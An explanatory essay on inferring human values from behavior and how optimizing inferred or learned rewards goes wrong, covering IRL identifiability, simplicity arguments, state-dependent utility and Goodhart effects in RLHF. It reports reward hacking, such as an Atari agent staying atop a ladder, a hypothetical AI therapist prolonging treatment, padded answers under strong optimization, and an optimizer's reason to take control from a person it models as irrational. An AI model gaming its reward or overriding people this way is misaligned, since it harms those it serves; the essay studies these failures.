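The theorem about changed environments applies to reward functions that can give different rewards for different outcomes of the same action. Many researchers use simpler reward functions that depend only on the current state and the action. A visit to the café would then score 5 however crowded it turned out to be, so a change in the crowds could not affect the score.

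Skalse and colleagues point out that this simplification may not be justified. It means assuming that the woman doesn't care whether the café is crowded once she has decided to go. If she does care, a score of 5 for the visit is correct only while the old probabilities hold.

The simplification also protects less than it seems to. Suppose that the visit scores 5 in itself, but that being in a quiet café adds 100 whatever she does there and being in a crowded one subtracts 100. Every reward still depends only on where she is and what she does. When the café is equally likely to be quiet or crowded, the extra amounts cancel on average, so she behaves as if they were absent. When it is crowded 90% of the time, the visit is worth 5 − 90 + 10 = −75. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, for one fixed set of transition probabilities, behavior determines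 such rewards only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the person never reaches. The shaping involves an average over the next states, so it can stop canceling when the probabilities change.

A new environment can also matter because it contains choices that the old one did not. If every route to a woman's office passes through a park, her walks to work do not show whether she likes parks, which a helper planning her holidays would need to know. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a version of this point and confirms in 200 randomly generated layouts that the remaining ambiguity depends on the layout. It also describes a pair of environments in which a reward function learned where the routes differ in more ways works in both, but one learned where they differ in fewer ways may fail in the other.

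Amin and Singh showed that watching a person in several environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. If the observer could establish that the café visit's average reward is 5 when the chance of a crowd is 50% and 4.2 when it is 90%, the two equations would fix the rewards at 4 with a crowd and 6 without one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method that chooses which conditions to observe next based on the remaining uncertainty about the rewards. The paper proves guarantees for the resulting reward function under any transition probabilities, as long as the conditions available for observation differ enough.

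### Which mistakes about the person can an observer afford?

Skalse and Abate also examine errors in the observer's model of how the person plans, some of which do no harm. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the best policy for anyone who takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally, whatever really causes her mistakes. The reluctant coffee drinker does not meet this condition, because she most often does what she values less.

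An observer who wants the full ranking of policies has much less room for error. The only harmless mistake is a wrong value of β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the observer thinks β is twice its true value, the inferred rewards will be half their proper size, which is only a change of units. An observer who assumes that the person is perfectly optimal has no room for error, because if the person plans in any other way, the observer is not guaranteed to find the right set of optimal policies.

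The discount rate is a particularly sensitive part of the model. In the example of the woman on her way to work, the original and shaped rewards both give the café route a value of 5.6 when γ is 0.9. If a helper plans with a γ of 0.95, the route is worth 2 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.8 under the original rewards and 92 + 0.95 × (−96) = 0.8 under the shaped ones. Going straight to the office is worth 5 under both. A helper slightly more patient than the woman would therefore stop at the café if it had inferred the original rewards, but skip it if it had inferred the shaped ones.

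Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who has the discount rate or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.5 means that the inferred reward function has almost nothing to do with the real one. As with the café crowds, the result limits what any method can guarantee, and the typical error may be smaller. It is still worrying, because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

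Skalse and Abate also prove that small departures from the assumed behavior can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, even when the observer has the discount rate and the environment right. This negative result is less worrying because the proof relies on people whose rewards are all close to zero, so that they hardly care about anything. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such people are probably rare.

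### People whose patience changes

A constant discount rate is a doubtful assumption about people. It implies that someone who would wait an extra day for a larger reward next month would also wait an extra day for it now. Experiments suggest that people are often less patient when the smaller reward is immediate. Hyperbolic discounting fits this behavior better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience.

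*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. If k is 1, successive rewards are weighted by 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

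The person's behavior depends on how she deals with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to her plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership without foreseeing her change of mind, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change and never buys the membership. With a constant discount rate, the conflict wouldn't arise and all three would behave alike.

Suppose the observer knows that she is naive and exactly how she discounts. Her behavior still fits a very different reward function, in which buying the membership is worth 1, exercising −2 and the benefits only 2. Under this reward function, she likes being a member and has little to gain from exercise. Before buying, membership without exercise is worth 1, and at the gym, exercising is worth −2 + 1 = −1. Both choices have the same values as before, so the two reward functions predict the same behavior, including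 how often she makes mistakes if she is naive in a Boltzmann-like way.

If a helper plans for her with a constant discount rate of 0.9, its best plan depends on which rewards it uses. With the original rewards, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, so the helper should get her to stay. With the alternative rewards, it is worth −2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2, so the helper should let her go home. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where activities must come to an end, for any reward function there is another that predicts the same behavior but has a different best policy under a constant discount rate. Their proof makes an exception when that rate equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present one, which is 0.5 in the gym example. They show that even at that rate, the best policies can differ in some longer sequences of choices.

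The ambiguity causes harm here because the helper discounts the future differently from the person it is helping. If it accepted her preferences at the gym door, it would let her go home under either reward function. To overrule them for the sake of her long-term interests, it has to know how much she values the benefits of exercise, and her behavior doesn't determine that.

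## How can interpretations that agree on every choice assign different or opposite values?

When the helper at the gym door replaced one part of the woman's planner, her way of discounting the future, two reward functions that had predicted the same behavior led to opposite advice. An optimizer usually replaces the whole planner. To predict a person, an observer applies the planner p to the reward function R and compares the result, p(R), with what the person does. An optimizer keeps R, discards p and looks for the highest score by its own methods. If an interpretation gets the planner and the reward function wrong in matching ways, the errors cancel in every prediction, but the error in the reward function remains when the optimizer discards the planner.

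A woman whose kitchen clock runs ten minutes fast will still catch her train if she always subtracts ten minutes. Her habit corrects the clock's error, so nobody could tell from her punctuality alone that the clock was wrong. A guest who doesn't subtract will leave the house too early.

Davidson's odd interpretation of "Rome" was harmless for the same reason, as long as the interpreter stuck to a single method. An optimizer that takes a person's values from an interpretation and its planning from somewhere else is mixing methods.

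### Three explanations that fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that ignores R and always produces π, so p(R) = π. The coffee drinker's mornings are therefore compatible with loving coffee, hating it or wanting to collect stamps. Similarly, if a planner can produce the observed policy, some reward function will make it do so. An observer who assumes that people are perfectly rational can therefore expect to find values that fit the assumption, and finding them is not evidence that the assumption is right.

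Three pairs are especially easy to construct, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Suppose the coffee drinker has a cup every morning unless she is ill. The rewards in the table depend only on whether an action is the one she would take.

| Planner | Reward for what she does | Reward for anything else | How often she errs | What an optimizer would do with the reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
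| Takes the highest-scoring action | 1 | 0 | Never | Help her to drink coffee when she is well and go without when she is ill |
| Takes the lowest-scoring action | −1 | 0 | Always | Keep coffee from her when she is well and press it on her when she is ill |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Never | Anything, because all outcomes score the same |

All three pairs predict her whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an optimizer has a reason to take control away from a person it models as irrational, because her choices score below the best possible. If it modeled her as always taking the lowest-scoring action, it would have that reason for every choice she makes.

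In the thirty-morning example, always stocking coffee risked a regret of 30, and so did always clearing it out. A cautious helper could instead toss a coin each morning, which gives an expected regret of 15 whether the woman is willing or reluctant. No policy can guarantee a lower expected regret, because any change that reduces it in one case raises it by the same amount in the other.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017, for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. For any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to inferred values. Since every reward function fits the person's behavior, the observer cannot rule out the one that gives the chosen policy this much regret. A conference reviewer of their submission thought that this step added little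 to Everitt's result, and that the paper's real contribution was its argument about simplicity.

The bound describes the worst case over all reward functions, including ones that nobody would seriously attribute to a coffee drinker. An observer with reason to ignore those could do much better than the bound.

### Would it help to prefer simpler interpretations?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, does not exclude far-fetched values, because the degenerate pairs are among the simplest available. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

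One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns any compatible pair into the person's policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A few short instructions also turn the policy into each of the degenerate pairs. For the habit, the program stores the policy as the planner and adds a reward of zero. For the planner that takes the highest-scoring action, the program adds a loop that compares scores and a rule that gives 1 to the action the policy selects. The programs for these pairs are therefore only slightly longer than the shortest program that produces a compatible pair.

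Reversing an interpretation also adds little complexity. Suppose a planner p and a reward function R give a sensible account of the coffee drinker. The program for the opposite account adds one minus sign in front of R and another in the planner, which then treats low scores as high ones. Even if the sensible account were the simplest of all, an account with exactly opposite values would be nearly as simple.

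Even a small difference in program length can matter a lot when length is used to assign probabilities, because the usual method halves the probability for each extra bit. If the two minus signs add 20 bits, the reversed account starts out about a million times less probable than the original. But the choice of programming language can remove the original's advantage. For example, a language with a built-in search instruction that finds the lowest score might need no extra bits for the planner that always takes the lowest-scoring action.

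Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of a person is the single character "0" and every other account is enormously long. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same account differ by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation take little code. This seems fair for the languages that programmers use. The contrived language also wouldn't help an observer, because its designer would already have to know the sensible account to give it the short name.

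Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help either. A measure that also counts running time still favors the fixed-habit planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would rule out all three pairs in the table, but an observer could still meet the requirement by treating the woman as acting from habit on weekdays and maximizing reward at weekends.

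The remaining step is to show that sensible accounts are more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this, and their support is mostly qualitative. A sensible account has to specify how large each of a person's biases is in each situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of a buyer must specify how much of each price comes from bias and how much from taste. Judgments about this vary between cultures, and some people change their minds about which choices are rational after hearing an argument. A specific account therefore seems to contain many decisions that were not determined by the behavior. The same reviewer called an earlier form of this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation Armstrong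 and Mindermann gave in response convincing.

### Does the argument prove too much?

One critic has replied that the same reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an interpreter combines a planner with a reward function. Physics also allows degenerate explanations, such as a universe that began as an empty void under a law that lists every later event. Yet few people conclude that simplicity cannot guide physicists to the real laws.

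The critic also doubts that a sensible account of a person must be more complex than a degenerate one. Every degenerate pair includes the person's whole policy. If the shortest way to generate that policy is to apply her real planner to her real values, the program for the degenerate pair contains the sensible pair and is slightly longer. This holds even though the sensible pair carries extra information about her biases. Similarly, a program that computes a million digits of pi is far shorter than the digits, although it also specifies a method of computing them.

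The critic seems to be right. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to think that a sensible account is complicated, but they needed to show that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the person's behavior. A defender can answer that a file containing both her policy and a map of her biases must be longer than one containing only the policy, unless some simple rule derives the map from the policy. Nobody has found such a rule after a long search. The critic's hypothesis is that the shortest program already provides the map without adding length. That depends on how brains produce behavior, which neither argument settles.

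The comparison with physics is less persuasive. Physicists can watch the same laws operate from many starting points, so they have some reason to trust a division into laws and initial conditions that works for all of them. Nobody can test a person's planner this way, by running it on a series of reward functions known in advance. The opposite account also remains a problem even if the sensible one is simplest. The critic is right that we could add a pair of canceling minus signs to any theory, but a physicist's calculation keeps both. Optimizing the inferred reward drops the planner's minus sign and keeps the reward's, so the optimizer pursues the opposite of the values in the sensible account.

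The critic also suspects that simplicity is not enough, partly because the shortest program for a person's behavior may not divide into a planner and a reward function, and we would then have to argue about which parts of it count as the person's values. In another of the critic's examples, a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. We can credit him with real concern and add a special excuse for each of these facts. A simpler explanation is that he wants to be thought generous, by others and by himself. An optimizer that accepted the first interpretation would send his money where it did the most good, while one that accepted the second might arrange a dinner in his honor. Simplicity favors the unflattering interpretation, which may be correct, but most of us would want to know more about him before acting on it.

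### Two rational ways to place the same bets

Interpretations can disagree about a person's values even when they all describe her as rational, because they may also disagree about what she believes. An observer might dismiss any interpretation in which she always chooses what she values least, since nobody believes that about a person, but the remaining interpretations can still disagree about her values.

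Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house against Bob. Only four tens would beat her. Bob has been playing confidently, and she must either call, which settles the hand, or fold. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated that Bob is very unlikely to have four tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has them. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions for this hand, yet calling is rational under both. An adviser who could see that Bob's cards were weak would tell her to call if she wanted the money and to fold if she wanted to flatter Bob.

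These interpretations agree on only one decision, and a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards would probably show which is right. But a person's beliefs and values can also compensate for each other across a range of choices. Suppose a window cleaner bets on the weather. If she will get one sum of money if it rains and another if it stays dry, she doesn't care which sum goes with which weather, whatever the two sums are. On the even-odds interpretation, she thinks rain is as likely as not and values money equally in all weather. On the rainy-day interpretation, she thinks the chance of rain is only 0.2, but money is worth four times as much to her when it rains, because she can't work.

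Suppose that, in either weather, doubling an amount of money doubles its value to her. A bet that pays r in rain and d in dry weather is then worth 0.5r + 0.5d on the even-odds interpretation and 0.2 × 4r + 0.8d = 0.8r + 0.8d on the rainy-day interpretation. The second value is always 1.6 times the first, so the two interpretations agree about every choice between bets on the weather.

An optimizer with an excellent forecast knows the true chance of rain is 0.2. It can arrange to pay her 100 if it rains or 60 if it stays dry, but not both.

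| | Even-odds interpretation | Rainy-day interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in rain, using her beliefs | 50 | 80 |
| 60 in dry weather, using her beliefs | 30 | 48 |
| 100 in rain, using the true chance | 20 | 80 |
| 60 in dry weather, using the true chance | 48 | 48 |

If the optimizer used her beliefs together with her values, it would choose the payment in rain under both interpretations, as she would. Once it replaces her beliefs with its own better forecast, it chooses the payment in dry weather under the even-odds interpretation but still chooses the payment in rain under the rainy-day interpretation. It could avoid this disagreement by keeping her beliefs, but then it would have to ignore that forecast.

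Economists and statisticians call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where "utility" means the value of an outcome to a person and a "state" is a way the world might turn out. Baccelli (2019) shows how to construct the alternatives in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. If a person's bets fit the probability p(s) for each state s, an observer can substitute any nonzero probabilities q(s) and multiply the utility of every outcome in state s by p(s)/q(s). The q(s) then cancels in every expected value, so the predicted bets stay the same. Changing the chance of rain from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies the value of money by 2.5 in rain and by 0.625 in dry weather, which gives the ratio of four to one. The optimizer should pay the window cleaner in rain if she thinks the chance of rain is below about 29%, and in dry weather if she thinks it is higher, but her bets fit every figure between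 0 and 100%.

Decision theorists had hoped to infer people's beliefs from their bets. The statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's choices can be described as maximizing expected utility, and his theorem seemed to assign her exactly one set of probabilities. But Baccelli explains that the probabilities are unique only if we assume that the value of money does not depend on the state. The economist Edi Karni calls this assumption a convention and notes that it has no consequences for choice. Savage's conditions cannot rule out the rainy-day interpretation, because any choices that satisfy them under one interpretation also satisfy them under the other.

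Baccelli gives an example, in the style of Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, in which the probability an observer infers depends on the currency. Suppose a dollar is worth one pound if it rains and two pounds if it stays dry. A woman who is equally willing to bet on rain or dry weather when the prizes are in pounds will value a dollar paid if it stays dry twice as much as a dollar paid if it rains. An observer who assumes that a pound always has the same value to her will infer that she puts the chance of rain at one half. An observer who assumes this of the dollar will infer one third, though her beliefs about the weather are the same in both cases.

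The problem also affects a method that Davidson worked on. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed that measuring a person's beliefs should start with finding an event that could serve as a fair coin. According to Baccelli, Davidson and his collaborator Patrick Suppes were among those who identified such an event from the person's bets alone. They gave the event a probability of one half if she didn't care whether she got the better prize when it happened or when it didn't. Rain passes this test for the window cleaner, whether she thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 or 0.2. The method therefore selects the even-odds interpretation by assuming that rain doesn't affect what money is worth to her.

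Most decision theorists who have studied the problem think that choices can reveal a person's beliefs about an event only when the person can influence it. Baccelli disagrees, but his exceptions concern people who do not maximize expected utility, such as someone who considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the least favorable of them. These exceptions also require an assumption about how values can vary from bet to bet. If someone maximizes expected utility and cannot influence the rain, no series of bets will reveal how likely they think it is.

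The window cleaner may still have a particular belief about rain. An observer can represent her bets with a probability of 0.5 or 0.2, but that doesn't show that she believes either one. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, considers several theories that determine the same preferences, including state-dependent utility, and concludes that they are not all psychologically equivalent. The two interpretations of the window cleaner seem to describe different states of mind. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.5, she has misjudged the weather, whereas if she believes it is 0.2, she has judged the weather correctly and is insuring herself against a day without work.

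### Mistaking means for ends

An interpretation can also go wrong by treating a means to a goal as a goal in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

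Their main example is a small mathematical model with three states, which we can picture as three kinds of day for a woman who likes to travel. An ordinary day scores 0. If she looks for a cheap flight, she has a 1% chance of finding one and spending the next day packing, which scores −1. After packing, she can leave for a one-day holiday, which scores 20, or spend another day packing. After the holiday, she returns to ordinary days.

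Her best policy is to look for a flight every ordinary day, pack once and go. On average she then has a hundred ordinary days for each day of packing and each day of holiday. That gives her 20 − 1 = 19 over 102 days, or about 0.19 a day. With a holiday reward of M and a chance ε (epsilon) of finding a flight, the general formula is

best average = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

Although she dislikes packing, she would exchange an ordinary day for a packing day, because a holiday comes next. A holiday gives her 20 and takes one day, on which she would otherwise have averaged 0.19, before she returns to ordinary life. Counting everything that follows, a holiday is therefore worth about 19.8 more than an ordinary day. Packing gives her −1 and takes another day, so a packing day, including the holiday it leads to, is worth about 18.6 more than an ordinary day.

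A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short episodes and ask which they prefer, on the assumption that they compare only the rewards received during each episode. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider what is likely to follow. When two episodes start from the same state and last a single step, the person's preference then depends only on how promising the two final states are. The method wrongly treats how promising a state is as its reward. With enough such comparisons to link all three states, the learned rewards are 0 for an ordinary day, 18.6 for packing and 19.8 for a holiday, apart from a constant that makes no difference.

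An optimizer with these rewards will get the woman to the packing stage and keep her there, because packing forever earns it 18.6 a day, while traveling whenever possible earns 18.6 + 19.8 every 102 days, or about 0.38 a day. Under her real reward function, she then receives −1 every day, the worst long-run average possible in this model.

The learned rewards match her real values on one-step comparisons, but not on all her possible choices. For example, she might have to choose between thirty straight days of packing, with a holiday still possible afterward, and thirty ordinary days. On Marklund and colleagues' account of how people choose, the packing is worth −30 + 18.6 = −11.4 relative to the ordinary days, so she will usually refuse it. Under the learned rewards, it would be worth more than 500, which implies that she would accept. An observer who collected such long comparisons could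 discover the mistake.

A method that keeps the same assumption may still learn an unsafe reward function from longer comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect such a method to learn some mixture of the immediate reward and the promise of what follows. They prove that even a little promise in the mixture leads to the worst outcome when the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again. With a holiday worth 20 and a 1% chance of a flight, a mixture of 93% reward and 7% promise is enough. Under that mixture, packing scores about 0.37 a day, while traveling whenever possible averages 0.20.

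Adding expected future reward to a reward function can be harmless. Under potential shaping, the traveler would gain 18.6 on reaching the packing stage and lose it on leaving, so another day there would gain her nothing. The mistaken reward function gives her 18.6 again for every day she stays. In 2024, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues studied a related case, where the learned reward is an action's advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best action available. If the learned advantages are exact, the best policies stay the same, but in their experiments agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly.

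Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about slight mixtures only for the three-state model, but they cite a similar failure in a video game. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key that completes the level. The learned reward function gave a high score to the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

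Their hypothetical case of an AI therapist shows how this might happen outside a game. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for increasingly long periods. A reward function learned from transcripts of good therapy might score each short success highly because it brings a cure nearer. A cured patient stops coming, so the system could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for years. The company that sold it would presumably notice and correct the score, but the system might then repeat some other step toward a cure.

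## Does a stronger optimizer widen the gap?

An AI therapist that could choose between only two exercises would rarely go wrong because of a small mistake in its reward function. If it searched a million conversations, it would be much more likely to find one that the function scores far too highly. An optimizer is stronger in this sense when it searches more options, or departs further from ordinary behavior, to get a higher score. More search usually widens the gap between the scores that two interpretations give the result. Whether it also makes the result worse depends on how the interpretations differ.

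### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a woman often goes to concerts with friends. She might go to hear the music, or she might go to see her friends. Her friends tend to turn up when the music is good, so most evenings score similarly under both interpretations. But the best evening for music might be a superb quartet that none of her friends want to hear, and the best for company might be a party with a terrible band. An evening that scores highest under one interpretation usually does so partly because of features that raise both scores and partly because of features that raise only that one.

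To put numbers on this, suppose that each interpretation's scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the correlation between them is 0.9. If we measure scores in standard deviations above an average evening, then

company score = 0.9 × music score + 0.44 × z,

where z is a normally distributed remainder that has nothing to do with the music score. The two interpretations agree about which of two random evenings is better 86% of the time. When a helper picks the evening with the highest music score, the remainder averages zero, so the expected company score is 0.9 times the music score.

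| Evenings to choose from | Company score of the best evening for music | Company score of the best evening for company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 3.24 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.38 | 4.86 | 0.49 |

The gap triples from the first row to the last, but the woman also ends up much better off. Even if she really goes for the company, a helper that picks the best of a million evenings by the music score gives her an evening worth 4.38, while a helper with the right interpretation but only ten evenings to choose from gives her one worth 1.54. So two interpretations can diverge more and more on the best option while optimizing either one keeps improving her evenings by both measures.

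The correlation matters much more than the amount of search. If it were 0, the best evening for music out of a million would be no better than average for company. If it were −1, as it is for the willing and reluctant coffee drinkers' opposite reward functions, the best option out of a million under one interpretation would score −4.86 under the other, and more search would lower that score further.

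The gap also grows slowly as the number of options rises. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the expected loss from choosing the highest-scoring of K options is at most 2√(2v ln K). Here v bounds the spread of the errors, as the variance does in the normal case. Going from a thousand options to a million raises this limit by only 41%.

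### A score that rises and then falls

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They use people's choices between pairs of outputs to train a **reward model**, a network that scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgment. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty of strength λ for departing from its original behavior. Under the best model for this objective, the probability of an output with score r is its original probability times e^(r/λ), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimization.

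Suppose a language model gives short answers 90% of the time, thorough answers 9% of the time and padded answers 1% of the time. Two reward models give 0 to a short answer and 1 to a thorough one. The lenient model gives 2 to a padded answer, and the strict model gives it −1. They give the same score to 99% of the language model's answers. The table shows what happens if developers optimize the lenient score.

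| Penalty | Share of padded answers | Average lenient score | Average strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| λ = 1 | 6% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| λ = 0.5 | 26% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| λ = 0.25 | 84% | 1.81 | −0.70 |

Mild optimization improves both scores, because it adds more thorough answers than padded ones. Strong optimization fills the output with padding.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives an exact formula for such changes. When developers optimize one score, the change in a second score equals the covariance between that second score and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. The covariance is taken over the original model's outputs, so someone with a trustworthy second score could predict the damage before any training. For the music and company scores, the formula gives a gain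 of 0.9/λ in the company score, which never turns into a loss. The strict score falls because the outputs with the highest lenient scores are the ones the two reward models disagree about.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-n, which generates n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. The claim can't apply to every pair of scores, since the company score keeps rising no matter how many evenings the helper searches.

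### Errors that are occasionally enormous

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study an extreme form of it, in which a policy gets an arbitrarily high score but no more true value than the original policy. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. This failure depends largely on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows.

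Their theorem about the training penalty assumes that the scores of the original model's outputs have a heavy tail and a finite average. Under that assumption, some policy has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the original model as small as we like. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one.

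For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces a score above 1,000 once in every thousand answers raises the average score by more than 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Producing a score above a million once in every million answers gives the same improvement with a KL divergence of 0.00003. If scores were normally distributed, the KL divergence needed for the same improvement would rise as the scores became more extreme.

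If the true value V has a light tail, a policy this close to the original can't have a much higher average true value, so nearly all of the improvement in score must come from errors. This part of the argument doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true values. But the argument shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

Kwa and colleagues also consider an optimizer that picks at random from all options scoring above a threshold t. They prove that as t rises, the average true value of its picks returns to the average of all options, under these conditions:

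- X and V are independent, and V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0.

Under these conditions, an extremely high score nearly always comes from a huge error in scoring an ordinary option, so optimizing for the score gives results no better or worse than picking at random.

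If instead the errors have a light enough tail and are independent of the true values, and the true values have a finite average but no upper limit, then the true value of the picks grows without limit as the threshold rises. Independence is essential. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values have a standard deviation of 1, and errors occur only for options worth between −1 and 1, where they average zero with a standard deviation of 2. A score above 4 is then more than 500 times as likely to come from one of these options as from an option worth more than 4. Raising the threshold further increases this imbalance, so the optimizer's picks are never worth much more than 1 on average.

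To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These scores do not behave like the 1/t³ example, though no search could cover every possible text. Kwa and colleagues suspect that when true quality falls during training, it is usually because the errors depend on the true values.

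### Values missing from the score

An interpretation may also leave out something the person values, perhaps because that value never affected the observed choices. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when the omitted values compete with the included ones for limited resources. In its example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100.

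Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. The designer tells it to maximize revenue plus quality, which are easier to measure. As it shifts resources toward them, it may pass through 5 units of everything, for a total of 20, the highest possible. It continues past that point because it can still get more revenue and quality, and it ends with 7.07 units of each and nothing of the other two. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than when it started.

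Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, it leaves every omitted value at its minimum. If any were left above the minimum, the optimizer could trade some of it for more of something that counts toward the score. This needn't be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. For the loss to exceed any given amount, they require the following:

- The person's total value is continuous and always rises when any one attribute rises, and so does the function that measures resource use.
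- The score omits at least one attribute and is continuous and increasing in those it includes.
- For any level of total value, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The total value then falls below the chosen level as the score approaches its maximum, whichever method the optimizer uses. This is guaranteed if and only if the compactness condition holds. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Each extra unit of revenue is worth less relative to the resources it uses, while the optimizer keeps taking those resources from something else.

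The theorem explains how optimizing a score can do real harm even when the designer values everything the score rewards, such as revenue and quality. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the omitted values compete with the scored ones for the same resources. A helper choosing concerts could often find better music without giving the person worse company to enjoy it with. A rule against changing anything outside the score would also limit the damage.

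### Can a small prediction error guarantee a good result?

Suppose outputs have true values from 0 to 5, and a reward model scores them all correctly except for one worthless output, which it scores 10. If that output appears once in a million samples, the model's average squared error is 0.0001. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring of ten samples will pick the worthless output about once in 100,000 attempts. An optimizer that picks from a million samples will pick it 63% of the time.

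According to *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the optimized policy may often produce outputs that were rare or absent in the data used to train the reward model. The reward model's average error on that data is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it scores those outputs.

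Under stronger assumptions, limits on prediction error also give limits on regret. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives such limits using the standard assumption of coverage, which roughly means that the training data include enough of the outputs a good policy would choose. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't need coverage but weakens as optimization gets stronger. It multiplies the reward model's typical error by a factor that, in the worst case, is e^(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest size of any score and λ gets smaller as optimization gets stronger. If m is 1, the factor is about 7 when λ is 1 and almost 5 billion when λ is 0.1. A bound that loose is not useful as a guarantee, although the actual loss may be far smaller.

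### Reward models that agree until someone optimizes them

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether equally accurate reward models lead to the same results. They trained T5 language models of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each size from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, they then turned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models of each size per task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, being a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate summaries of news articles.

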